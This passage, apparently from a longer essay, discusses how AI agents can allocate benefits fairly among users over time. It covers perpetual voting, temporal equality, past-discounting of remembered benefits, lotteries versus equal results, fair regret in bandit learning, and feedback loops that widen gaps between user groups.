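Groups that vote repeatedly face the same problem. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) describes five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. A majority vote would send them to a French restaurant every time, but it seems fair to eat Indian food two weeks out of five.

One of Lackner's rules gives each voter a weight of $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of past decisions that went the way she wanted. The friends choose the restaurant whose supporters have the greatest total weight.

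| Week | Weight for French | Weight for Indian | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | French |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Indian |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | French |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | French (after a tie) |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | Indian |

This rule gives each side its share when preferences stay the same. But if the options and preferences keep changing, it can leave someone on the losing side for any number of rounds in a row, which Lackner calls a dry spell. Another rule adds 1 to a voter's weight whenever she loses and resets it to 1 when she wins. With five voters, nobody can then lose eight times in a row, but the rule doesn't guarantee proportional shares. A more complicated rule, Perpetual Consensus, guarantees proportional shares and also limits dry spells. A designer who wants both fair long-run shares and a limit on how long anyone waits therefore has to check for each separately.

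Which part of the past the agent records also matters. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) reports Lackner and Maly's proof that no rule of this weighted kind can give proportional shares if the weights depend only on how often each person has lost. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) extends the idea of fairness over time to the answers an AI system gives. A university might not object to being left out of one list of suggestions, but it would object if the system kept leaving it out despite its suitable courses.

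### Whole lives or moments

Philosophers have usually held that equality concerns people's lives as a whole, so a bad decade can offset a good one. Dennis McKerlie challenged this view in 1989. Temkin, who agrees with much of his criticism, imagines that God has two equally deserving servants. For forty years one enjoys every blessing while the other lives in misery, then they swap places for another forty. Their lives are equally good overall, but Temkin doesn't think this answers the complaint that God treated them unequally. He says the same of a caste system in which everyone spends an equal time in each caste.

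McKerlie considers an alternative that adds up the inequality between people at each moment. The strongest argument against it is that it counts taking turns as just as bad as permanent disadvantage. Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, divide lives into four stages. In one society, half the people have 10, 10, 0 and 0, and the others have 0, 0, 10 and 10. In another, half have 10 at every stage and the others always have 0. Adding up the gaps makes the two societies equally bad, because the gap is 10 at every stage in both. Yet the second is plainly worse. Judging only the present also ignores what someone went without in the past.

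Galanis and Veneziani prefer to compare people at the same stage of life, such as one person's childhood with another's. In their ideal, everyone's life follows the same pattern, so whole lives are equal and people don't change places between better and worse off. An AI assistant following this approach would compare each user's first month with other users' first months, whenever they joined. Temkin thinks each of the three comparisons is plausible in some cases and implausible in others.

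Another argument against judging fairness over whole lives comes from Parfit's work on personal identity. As *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability* explains, Parfit thought that a life may be more like a series of selves than the life of one fixed person. If so, giving a man extra help because he had a hard childhood is like compensating him for what happened to somebody else. The argument might matter over forty years, but hardly over the months in which people share an office assistant.

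For an AI agent, it is more useful to ask whether later help can make up for a lack of help now. It often can in an office, but not in ARMMAN's programme. For medical care, *Health, priority to the worse off, and time* accepts that whole lives matter but gives strong priority to people whose present and future health is worse. An agent that handles both urgent and routine requests may therefore need to divide routine help over a long period and limit how long anyone waits for urgent help.

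### Letting the past fade

A perfect memory keeps every past benefit at full value for ever. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose that the agent should gradually forget. At each step, it shrinks user $i$'s remembered total and adds the new benefit:

$$Z_i^t=\gamma_p Z_i^{t-1}+u_i^t.$$

Here $u_i^t$ is the benefit at step $t$ and $\gamma_p$, the past-discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent remembers nothing, and at 1 it remembers everything. A benefit from $k$ steps ago counts $\gamma_p^{\,k}$ times as much as a new one, so its weight halves every

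$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln\gamma_p}$$

steps. This half-life is about 7 steps if $\gamma_p$ is 0.9, 69 if it is 0.99 and 693 if it is 0.999. The total weight on the past is like that of remembering the last $1/(1-\gamma_p)$ steps equally, or 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. A designer who picks a half-life should also consider how long a step is. If each request is a step, a busy office might get through 69 of them in a morning.

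Kumar and Yeoh use an example to show why some memory is necessary. Alice and Bob repeatedly divide a cake and a doughnut, one item each. Alice gets a benefit of 0.2 from the cake and 0.5 from the doughnut, and Bob gets 0.3 and 0.5. If the agent applies maximin to each step alone, it always gives Alice the doughnut, because that leaves the worse-off person with 0.3 instead of 0.2. After 100 steps, Alice has 50 and Bob has 30. If the agent instead gave Alice the doughnut 60 times and Bob 40 times, they would have 38 each, which is better for Bob although the total falls from 80 to 76.

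An agent with a very short memory repeats the mistake. In this example, Alice still gets every doughnut if $\gamma_p$ is a third or less, because her remembered lead never becomes large enough to change the choice. A longer memory limits the recent gap, but the total gap can still grow. If $\gamma_p$ is 0.9 and Alice's remembered lead stays at 1 unit, her real lead grows by 0.1 units at every step, because the agent forgets that much each time.

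A newcomer creates the opposite problem. Suppose the agent hands out one unit of benefit per step, and Bob joins after Alice has been the only user for ten steps. An agent that applies maximin with perfect memory gives Bob the next ten units so that he catches up. If Alice had been alone for 1,000 steps, Bob would get the next 1,000. Kumar and Yeoh say this could be unfair to Alice, since Bob wasn't there when she received her early benefits. With $\gamma_p$ at 0.9, Bob gets five units in a row before the agent serves Alice again if she was alone for ten steps, and seven if she was alone for 1,000.

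The agent could also protect Alice without forgetting the past, and this may be better. It could start Bob's total at the lowest total among existing users and remember everything from then on, as the scheduler that counts tokens does for customers who come back after a break. Bob then couldn't claim anything for the time before he joined, but he would keep his claim if the agent neglected him afterwards, whereas past-discounting erases both claims at the same rate.

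Whether Bob deserves to catch up also depends on why he was absent. If he has just been hired, Alice owes him nothing for the months before he joined. If he couldn't use the assistant because it didn't understand his language, his claim is much stronger. If we compare users at the same stage, as Galanis and Veneziani suggest, even a new employee has some claim to priority, because Alice had the agent to herself for her first ten steps.

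### Ten recipients and 10,000 steps

Kumar and Yeoh also give a computational reason for forgetting. Suppose each benefit is at most 1 and the agent records totals to the nearest tenth. After 10,000 steps, a total that includes every benefit in full could have any of about 100,000 values. With $\gamma_p$ at 0.99, the remembered total can never exceed 100, so about 1,000 values are enough however long the agent runs. Storing the average benefit per step doesn't help, because the agent must know how many steps have passed to update the average, and that number keeps growing.

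They tested this with a simulated agent that gave two items per step to ten recipients. Two recipients usually benefited more from an item than the others, so an agent that maximized only the total benefit would always choose them. The researchers trained agents with PPO on episodes of between 100 and 10,000 steps. Most of the reward came from improvements in fairness, measured in some runs by the lowest remembered total and in others by the Nash product. They trained each agent for a million steps and repeated every version ten times.

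Agents without memory produced very unequal results at every episode length. Perfect memory worked well in episodes of up to about 500 steps but did worse in longer ones, and at 10,000 steps it was no better than no memory. Agents that gradually forgot could still learn fair policies in the longest episodes. The best rate of forgetting, set by $\gamma_p$, depended on the fairness objective. A $\gamma_p$ of 0.9 was enough for the Nash product, but maximin needed 0.99, probably because the agent gets a fairness reward only when the worst-off recipient's total changes, and so has less to learn from.

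The researchers measured inequality by what recipients had received over the whole episode, counting old benefits in full. By that standard, the agents that forgot did better in long episodes than the agents that remembered everything. The experiment is therefore evidence that forgetting can be a good way to train an agent to be fair over a long period, but not that old benefits matter less.

Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that perfect memory might work with enough training, though they expect it to need much more. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because agents in long episodes had far fewer chances to see how an episode turned out. A million training steps amount to 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. A fairer test would give every agent the same number of episodes and include a memory that stores only the gaps between recipients, which stay small if the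 agent treats them fairly.

An agent does not always have to learn how to use its memory. In this simulation, a rule that always gave the items to the two recipients with the lowest totals would keep everyone's totals close together for any number of steps, though it would ignore who benefited most. Kumar and Yeoh's *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) describes another method, which starts with an agent that has already learned to maximise benefits and adjusts its choices using running totals of what everyone has received, without further training. The paper reports good results in simulations of ride-sharing, help for homeless people and job allocation. Where a method like this works, a designer can keep a complete record and decide on moral grounds how much of it should count.

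### Do old inequalities matter less?

The moral case for forgetting rests partly on psychological research, cited by Kumar and Yeoh, showing that people find distant events less important and become more willing to forgive. *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* reports two experiments on actions set at various times between today and the Middle Ages. In the first, participants blamed people less for actions further in the past, but the decline was smaller for very harmful actions such as sexual assault. A single $\gamma_p$ can't reproduce this pattern, because it makes large and small losses fade at the same rate. People who blame someone less may also still think the victim deserves compensation.

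Other studies suggest that people do consider the distant past when they decide who should get help. *Attitudes on past-in-present educational discrimination* (Bunel and Tovar, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of Americans about people whose chances of getting a job were still lower because of past discrimination in education. A significant majority supported compensating them even though it was costly. In *Health priorities and public preferences* (Dolan and Tsuchiya, 2005), 100 people ranked groups of patients who differed in their past and future years of life and health. The number of years patients had already lived strongly affected the rankings, which fits a concern for whole lives better than a view in which the past counts for less as time passes.

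Surveys can show which rule users would accept, but not what the agent owes to someone it neglected. Even if most people did care less about old inequalities, they could be wrong. *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality* (2021) studies a tendency to assume that things are better and more right simply because they have existed for a long time. Someone with this bias might accept a colleague's permanent place at the back of the queue because the colleague has always been there.

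Surveys could help a designer choose how an agent should discount past neglect. Researchers could describe an office assistant that neglected one member of a team and ask people how much extra help she should get now. They could vary how long ago the neglect happened, whether she was on the team at the time and whether it still affects her work. If the answers depended mainly on the date, a half-life, which halves the weight of past neglect after each fixed period, would be a reasonable summary of what people think. If they depended mainly on lasting harm, the agent should keep a loss on record until somebody has made up for it, however old it is.

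## Equal chances or equal results, and who pays for the agent's learning

An agent can give its users equal chances and still leave them with very unequal results. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide which of two users gets one indivisible unit of benefit. Each user expects half a unit, so the product of their expected benefits is 0.25. But one user will get 1 and the other 0, so the product of their actual benefits will be 0. Judging fairness *ex ante* means comparing users' prospects before the toss, and judging it *ex post* means comparing what they have afterwards.

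The table adds two policies. The agent could always give the unit to user 1, or it could take a different action that gives each user 0.4 for certain.

| Policy | Product of expected benefits (ex ante) | Expected product of benefits (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| Always favour user 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | **0.25** | 0 |
| Give each user 0.4 | 0.16 | **0.16** |

Flipping a coin to decide which user benefits is better than giving both users something if we judge by their chances beforehand (ex ante), but no better than favouritism if we judge by the results (ex post). Many people would reject both conclusions.

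### Is a lottery fair?

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's article, the economist Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi's premise that the overall ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory. Under that premise, if giving the unit to user 1 is as good as giving it to user 2, tossing a coin between them is equally good, because the average of two equal numbers is the same number. Diamond argued that the toss is better because it gives both people a chance. People who object to unequal results reject ex-ante Pareto instead.

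The philosopher John Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, a lottery gives them equal chances, which partly substitute for equal shares. A lottery is therefore fairer than favouritism but less fair than an equal division. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that, in his view, people with equal claims who all get the same amount are treated with perfect fairness, even if they all get nothing. Throwing away the thing they both claim would therefore be fair, but Broome doesn't think fairness is all that matters, and the waste would be a good reason not to do it.

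When claims are unequal, Broome favours a weighted lottery. A user whose claim is twice as strong as another's would have a two-thirds chance of winning. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate.

Someone who judges fairness ex post can reply that a chance is not a benefit. A patient who loses a lottery for a drug is as ill as one the doctor passed over out of favouritism. This reply is strong when the agent could have given everyone something, but much weaker when every available policy leaves somebody with nothing, as when ARMMAN has fewer calls than mothers. A lottery among women with equal claims then gives results no worse than always favouring the same kind of woman, so Diamond's argument is a good reason to prefer the lottery.

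Diamond's view raises a puzzle, though, because someone who always preferred a toss to a certain winner would never stop tossing. Once the coin has landed in user 1's favour, giving her the unit makes her the certain winner, while another toss would give both users a chance again. The natural answer is that user 2 has already had her chance. An agent that follows this answer needs a fairness memory that records the chances users have had as well as the benefits they have received.

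### Expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns

Researchers in reinforcement learning disagree about the same question. Let $G$ be the list of users' returns and $W$ a welfare function. If $W$ is concave, meaning that the average of two lists never scores less than the average of their scores, then

$$\mathbb{E}[W(G)]\le W(\mathbb{E}[G]).$$

The left side is *expected welfare*, calculated by scoring the users' returns in each run and then averaging the scores. The right side is the *welfare of expected returns*, calculated by averaging each user's returns across runs and then scoring those averages.

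Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every run and even only on average. They compare the coin toss with a policy that gives each user slightly less than 0.5 for certain, using the square root of the Nash product as the score. The coin toss scores higher on expected returns, at 0.5, but it scores 0 in every actual run, so its expected welfare is 0.

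In another of their examples, a designer who checks only expected returns would miss a difference in the actual results. Chance first gives one of ten users a benefit of 1, and the agent must then give 1 each to nine of the ten. If the agent remembers who was lucky and leaves that user out, everyone ends up with 1. If it leaves out a user at random, each user's expected total is still 1, but there is a 90% chance that one user ends up with nothing and another with 2. The welfare of expected returns is the same for both policies.

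Siddique and colleagues take the opposite side in their August 2026 paper on adjusting a trained agent's choices. They write that maximising expected welfare cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that a designer must maximise the welfare of expected returns instead. But nonlinearity explains why the two aims differ without showing which is fair.

Their own method pursues expected welfare. At each step, it rewards the agent for the increase in the Gini welfare of users' totals so far. These increases add up to the welfare of the final totals, so maximising expected reward maximises expected welfare. The researchers then score the average of the returns over many runs, which tests the other aim. With Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the coin toss would score 0.5 on this test, although every run scores only 0.33.

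A better argument for using expected returns appears in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024), which quotes an earlier survey's advice to do so when "the policy will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes". That survey, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), compares a policy that gives each of two objectives an average of 1.5 per step with one that gives each an average of 1. The first policy is better for both objectives if the returns from many runs add up. If each run is judged separately, the first policy is worse because it scores zero every time.

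The survey's advice applies to users only if the same people are present for every run. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades the chance of a cure against side effects. A clinic may use the same plan thousands of times, but each patient cares about her own outcome rather than the average, because she doesn't benefit when other patients do well.

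Fan and colleagues' aim is therefore better for an agent whose users experience only one run, but it has two drawbacks. It doesn't distinguish a coin toss from favouritism, as the earlier table shows. It also makes the best choice depend on the exact form of the welfare function. Suppose a coin toss gives both users 1 or both nothing, and the alternative guarantees each user 0.6. The expected product of the users' benefits is 0.5 for the toss and 0.36 for the alternative, so the toss is better. If we take the square root of the product in each run, the expected scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the alternative is better. The product and its square root always rank guaranteed results in the same order, but they imply different attitudes to risk.

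A designer who finds both aims partly right can combine the two scores. In the first table, their simple average is 0 for favouritism, 0.125 for the coin and 0.16 for giving each user 0.4. Most people would probably rank the three options the same way. If the ex ante score has more than 64 per cent of the weight, the coin scores highest.

### Many small draws

The choice between the two aims matters less when chance decides many small things. Suppose the agent divides the unit into $N$ equal parts and tosses a separate coin for each. The expected product of the two users' benefits is then

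$$\frac14\Big(1-\frac1N\Big).$$

The expected product of benefits is 0 for a single toss, 0.125 for two, 0.225 for ten and 0.2475 for a hundred. The product of expected benefits is 0.25 for any number of tosses, so the two are almost the same after a hundred. An agent that chooses background music by lottery, one song at a time, will give its listeners roughly equal results within a few days.

The draws have to be independent. If a single toss each morning decides whose requests the assistant handles first all day, a hundred requests over four days amount to only four draws, and the expected product is 0.1875. Each user also has to take part in many draws and benefit more than once, which ARMMAN's limit of one call per woman ruled out.

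Over many draws, the gap between the users keeps growing in absolute terms, even though it shrinks as a share of the total. If each toss is for a whole unit, the gap is typically about 10 units after 100 tosses (10 per cent of the total) and about 100 units after 10,000 (1 per cent). An agent that remembers who got what can avoid this by having users take turns. It needs a lottery only when there won't be enough turns for everyone.

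### Users who disagree about the future

Users may also disagree about what will happen, and then a policy that looks good to all of them in advance can leave one with nothing. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each gets a benefit of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

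If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

Critch and Russell prove that this happens generally. Any policy that is Pareto optimal when each user judges by her own beliefs gives the users starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. After observing $o$, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

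$$w_1P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

Here $P_i(o)$ is the probability user $i$ originally gave to what the agent has since observed, allowing for the agent's own actions. $\mathbb{E}_i[U_i\mid o,a]$ is the benefit user $i$ would expect from the action, given her beliefs and the observations. Each user's weight therefore rises or falls with how well she predicted events.

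This is because people care in advance about what the agent will do in the situations they expect to arise. What the robot does with a red cake affects Alice's expectations nine times as much as Bob's, so if they start with equal weights, a red cake gives Alice nine times Bob's weight. Giving her all of it then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200. If Alice and Bob had each been only 60 per cent sure, her weight would be 1.5 times his. The robot would then split the cake, because a whole cake is worth only 50 per cent more to her than half a cake. If users share beliefs, the weights never change, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

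Small differences in prediction can add up to a very large difference in weight. Suppose user 1 is certain that 60 per cent of a company's customers will accept an offer, and user 2 is certain that 50 per cent will. If 60 of the first 100 accept, user 1's weight becomes 7.5 times user 2's. If 300 of the first 500 accept, it becomes more than 23,000 times user 2's. By then, an assistant that followed the formula would ignore user 2 whenever their interests conflicted. The shift would be much smaller if user 2 had been unsure of the figure, because she would have assigned a higher probability to the actual result.

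Critch and Russell suggest that allowing for such bets could make people more willing to share an AI system, such as an office assistant for a team. They assume that the users know one another's beliefs and still disagree. They note that the arrangement works only if people remain willing to honour it after the bets are settled.

The users' advance agreement is a weak defence of the result, because they agree for incompatible reasons. Alice and Bob each expect 27, or 54 in total, but no division of the cake can give them more than 40. The bet lowers their total benefit to 30, whatever colour the cake is. The product of their benefits is 400 with an even split, while with the bet they expect it to be 729 and it turns out to be 0. Two investors may be free to gamble with their own money, but a colleague who made a poor forecast in January still needs the assistant's help in December. A designer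 can guarantee her a minimum, but then users may be able to think of a policy that they would all have preferred at the start.

### Early users and later users

An agent that is still learning also puts its users' benefits at risk. It has to try several options to find out which works best, and the people it tries them on may get worse service so that later users get better. A clinical trial is the standard example. If the agent maximises the sum of benefits, a loss to an early patient is acceptable whenever later patients gain more.

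Suppose an agent serves $T$ users, one after another, and chooses one of $k$ options for each. The best option gives an average benefit of $\mu^*$, but the agent doesn't know which option that is. Let $m_t$ be user $t$'s expected benefit, averaged over both luck and the agent's random choices. *Regret* is the amount by which the agent falls short of always choosing the best option. Ordinary average regret compares $\mu^*$ with the plain average of the users' expected benefits. *Nash regret* compares it with the geometric mean, which is the $T$th root of their product:

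$$\text{Nash regret}=\mu^*-\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}m_t\Big)^{1/T}.$$

*p-mean regret* uses the p-mean instead:

$$\text{p-mean regret}=\mu^*-\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose the best option gives a benefit of 1. While the agent is learning, the first 10 of 100 users have an expected benefit of only 0.1, and the other 90 have an expected benefit of 1.

| Measure | Mean of expected benefits | Regret |
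|---|---|---|
| Average ($p=1$) | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Nash ($p=0$) | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| $p=-1$ | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| $p=-2$ | 0.30 | 0.70 |

These measures judge fairness ex ante, by the benefit each user can expect before the agent chooses an option. Suppose one of ten options gives a benefit of 1 and the others give nothing. If the agent picks at random, each user's expected benefit is 0.1, although on average nine users in ten get nothing. If the agent instead tries the options in a fixed order that starts with a useless one, the first user's expected benefit is 0, which makes the whole score 0 for any $p$ of zero or below. An agent can therefore score much better on these measures by choosing at random whom to experiment on, even if just as many people get a bad option.

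### The price of strict fairness

Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, worked out how much regret is unavoidable when $p$ is negative. They write $q=-p$, so a larger $q$ means stricter fairness. They assume that no option is harmful on average, as when doctors have already screened the treatments for safety. For $q$ above 1, whatever method the agent uses, its worst-case regret grows at least as fast as

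$$\sigma\,\frac{k^{q/2}}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how widely individual results vary around an option's average. For $q$ up to 1, the corresponding figure is $\sigma\sqrt{k/T}$, the same as for average regret. Fairness as strict as $p=-1$ therefore doesn't change how regret grows with the number of options, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

Beyond that point, adding options requires many more users. To keep regret the same when the number of options doubles, the agent needs about twice as many users if $q$ is 1 but eight times as many if $q$ is 3. The best earlier method would have required sixteen times as many at $q=3$.

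The proof considers a case in which one of the $k$ options gives an average benefit of $\mu$ and the others average zero. At first the agent can only guess, so a user's expected benefit is $\mu/k$. The p-mean turns this into a penalty of about $k^q$ for each such user. The agent also learns most slowly at this stage, because its chance of choosing the good option limits how fast it gains information. It has to serve around $\sigma^2/\mu^2$ users just to double that chance from $1/k$ to $2/k$. The total penalty is therefore at least about $k^q\sigma^2/\mu^2$.

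When this total is about as large as $T$, the agent loses a substantial part of $\mu$. That happens when $\mu$ is about $\sigma k^{q/2}/\sqrt T$, which gives the formula. The agent would find a much better option sooner, and would lose less by missing a much worse one.

### Protecting people while the agent learns

Earlier methods tried all the options equally often at the start. A user's chance of getting the best option then stays at about $1/k$ until the agent has tested everything, so the penalty of $k^q$ falls on about $k$ times as many people as necessary. Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-HARE, avoids this by testing a few options thoroughly before it knows much about the rest:

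1. The agent puts the options in a random order.
2. It takes users in pairs. One member of each pair gets an option that the agent is testing, and a coin decides which member that is. The schedule of tests favours options near the front of the order. It runs 1; 1, 2; 1, 3; 1, 2, 4; 1, 5 and so on, listing the divisors of each whole number in turn, so the option in position $r$ comes up in proportion to $1/r$.
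3. The other member of the pair gets the safest option known so far, which the researchers call the anchor. For each option, the agent subtracts a margin of error from the average result, and the anchor is the option with the highest figure, provided that it is above zero. An option with an average of 0.6 and a margin of 0.2 counts as 0.4. If no option qualifies yet, both users get the option under test.
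4. The agent stops testing in pairs when it has an anchor and has tried every option often enough to make the margins of error small compared with the anchor's figure. From then on, it chooses the option with the highest average *plus* margin of error, a standard rule that favours options that are either good or still uncertain. With high probability, every option it now chooses is at least half as good as the best.

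Because the order is random, the best option has a $1/k$ chance of being first and a $2/k$ chance of being in the first two. Users' expected benefits therefore rise in steps as the agent works down the order, instead of staying low until testing ends. The algorithm's regret grows at the lowest possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

In one simulated run with 200 options, five had average benefits of 200 to 1,000 and the rest had 10. Users' expected benefit stayed at about 25 throughout the first phase with an earlier algorithm that tested all options equally, but with UCB-HARE it rose each time the agent found a better anchor. When the researchers raised $q$ to 10 and 20, the regret of both algorithms levelled off, because the score then depends almost entirely on the worst-treated user. In the hard case from the proof, the first user's expected benefit is at most $\mu/k$ under any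 method that works for every possible position of the good option. Under strict maximin, the agent would therefore have no reason to give later users a higher expected benefit than that.

A designer can often avoid most of this loss, because the proof depends on the agent starting with no decent option. Suppose a clinic already has a treatment at least half as good as the best one, and each early patient has an even chance of getting it. Then nobody's expected benefit is below a quarter of the maximum, however many new treatments the clinic tests.

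Users also lose less while the agent learns if the options resemble one another. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) describes each option by $d$ features and assumes that its average benefit is a weighted sum of them. An assistant might describe thousands of ways of writing a summary by their length, tone and level of detail, and so learn something about all of them from each trial. Nash regret then scales roughly as $d/\sqrt T$, whatever the number of options. During the early phase, each user has a 50% chance of getting an option chosen to help the agent learn. Otherwise she gets one drawn from a mixture whose expected benefit is at least $1/(d+1)$ of the best option's.

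All these results assume that each user comes once and leaves. In an office, the people an assistant experiments on this month will usually share the benefit next month, so the designer mainly has to make sure that it doesn't experiment on the same person every time. The agent can record who has had the experimental option and test the next one on somebody else.

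## Whether small gaps between users grow by themselves

An agent also learns from ordinary use, and learns most about the people who use it most. If it serves one group slightly worse, some members of that group will leave or use it less. The agent then has less data about the people who remain and may serve them even worse. This is a *feedback loop*, in which users' reactions to the agent's service change the service they get next.

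If small gaps grow this way, correcting one early may take much less effort than correcting it late, and even someone who cares only about the total benefit can have a reason to act. If gaps shrink on their own, a correction may take more effort than it is worth. Poor service can drive people away in both cases, so evidence that it does isn't enough to determine whether gaps grow or shrink.

### A 55:45 split

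Suppose an agent has two groups of users, and each group gains 100 users a month. The agent knows larger groups better, so a group that makes up a share $s$ of all users loses a fraction $0.5-0.4s$ of its members each month. If the groups are equal in size, each loses 30 per cent a month and levels off at about 333 users.

If the split is 55:45, the larger group loses 28 per cent a month and the smaller one 32 per cent. At those rates they would level off at 357 and 313 users, a split of about 53:47, so the gap shrinks even though the larger group gets better service throughout. If the fraction lost is instead $0.7-0.8s$, equal groups still lose 30 per cent, but a 55:45 split moves towards 57:43, so the gap grows.

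| Fraction lost each month | Losses at 55:45 | Split those losses lead to | Actual split after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5-0.4s$ | 28% and 32% | 53:47 | 51:49 |
| $0.7-0.8s$ | 26% and 34% | 57:43 | 65:35 |

If equal groups lose a fraction $\ell$ each month, and the loss falls by $b$ for each unit of share, the difference $D$ between the groups' sizes follows

$$D_{t+1}=\Big(1-\ell+\frac b2\Big)D_t.$$

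The gap shrinks by 10 per cent a month in the first case and grows by 10 per cent a month in the second. The dividing line is $b=0.6$, where ten extra points of share lower a group's monthly losses by six points. So whether the gap grows depends on how strongly data affects the service and how strongly the service affects whether users stay. Newcomers tend to narrow the gap, because 100 people join each group every month however well the agent serves it.

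A gap between groups can grow without lowering the total number of users. In the second case, the total rises from 667 to 716 over the year because the larger group gains more members than the smaller group loses. Someone who cared only about the total would not try to narrow this gap. The total would be more likely to fall if the agent already knew the larger group so well that more data hardly improved its service to them.

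### Minority users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this loop mathematically. In their model, the number of users in group $k$ changes from one round to the next according to

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of users in group $k$, $R_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction of its users who stay at that error, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. After each round, the developers retrain the system to minimise the average error over its current users, so a larger group has more influence on the result.

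In one of their examples, the system must predict a single number for everybody. The right answer is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. A user's error $R$ is the squared distance between the prediction and the right answer, and a fraction $e^{-R}$ of users stay. With equal groups, the best prediction is 0 and everyone has an error of 1. If the first group grows to 55 per cent of users, the best prediction moves to 0.1. The first group's error falls to 0.81 and the second's rises to 1.21, so 44 per cent of the first group stay but only 30 per cent of the second. If equal numbers of newcomers then join each group, the split widens to about 56:44.

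If the error is measured as distance instead of squared distance, the system jumps to the larger group's answer as soon as that group has any majority. Hashimoto and colleagues show that the equal split is then unstable no matter how users respond to errors.

Their remedy is to train the system for the worst case. The designer decides how small a group to protect, and the program minimises the error under the least favourable reweighting of users that this allows. In practice, it picks a threshold $\eta$ and minimises the average of

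$$\max(0,\ \text{error}-\eta)^2.$$

With a threshold of 0.4, errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 contribute 0, 0.01 and 0.25. Training therefore gives no weight to people who are already served well and the most weight to the largest errors, and it doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. In a simulated classification task, two groups began with similar accuracy, but chance fluctuations eventually led ordinary training to favour one of them. In most runs, the other group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. With worst-case training, it stayed at about 80 per cent.

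The remedy resembles maximin and shares its main weakness, which is that it cannot distinguish a user whose requests are hopeless or nonsensical from a member of a badly served minority. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could exploit this. They also consider the method unsuitable for loans or admissions, because the people for whom the model makes the largest errors may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

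They tested the method on predictive typing, in which a system suggests the next word. They trained systems on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and standard American English in five proportions, and used both ordinary and worst-case training for each mixture. A thousand online workers each copied ten tweets in one of the two dialects using one of the ten resulting systems. The workers then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system.

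From these answers, the researchers simulated the outcome over time. Worst-case training raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the fraction who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. The other group's figures fell slightly. If the number of newcomers, $b_k$, is constant and a fraction $\nu$ of users stay, a group levels off at $b_k/(1-\nu)$ users, so raising $\nu$ from 0.7 to 0.85 doubles its size.

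However, the workers in the experiment copied other people's tweets in a dialect the researchers had assigned to them, then answered a hypothetical question about staying or leaving. The experiment is good evidence that the mix of training data affects how people feel about a system, but weaker evidence about how many would quit.

### Recommenders that learn from their own suggestions

Users who stay can still lose out if a recommender learns from choices that its own suggestions have shaped. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated 20 rounds of film recommendations, starting from about a million real ratings by 4,331 men and 1,709 women. In each round, the program trained a recommender, gave every user a list, chose a film from it for them and added an invented rating to the data.

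With all three algorithms tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round. The record of women's tastes, measured by film genre, also drifted further from its starting point than men's did. It moved towards the initial average for all users, which mostly reflected men's tastes because men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings. A recommender that relied on this record would have had less and less accurate information about what women liked.

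Part of this result comes from how the simulation worked. The program chose films mainly by their position on the list, so a woman could "watch" something she would never have picked, and the recommender would count it as evidence of her taste. Real users can ignore a bad suggestion, search for something else or complain, and any of these might slow the drift. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the recorded tastes changed, not what anyone actually liked.

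### Fair lists and unequal networks

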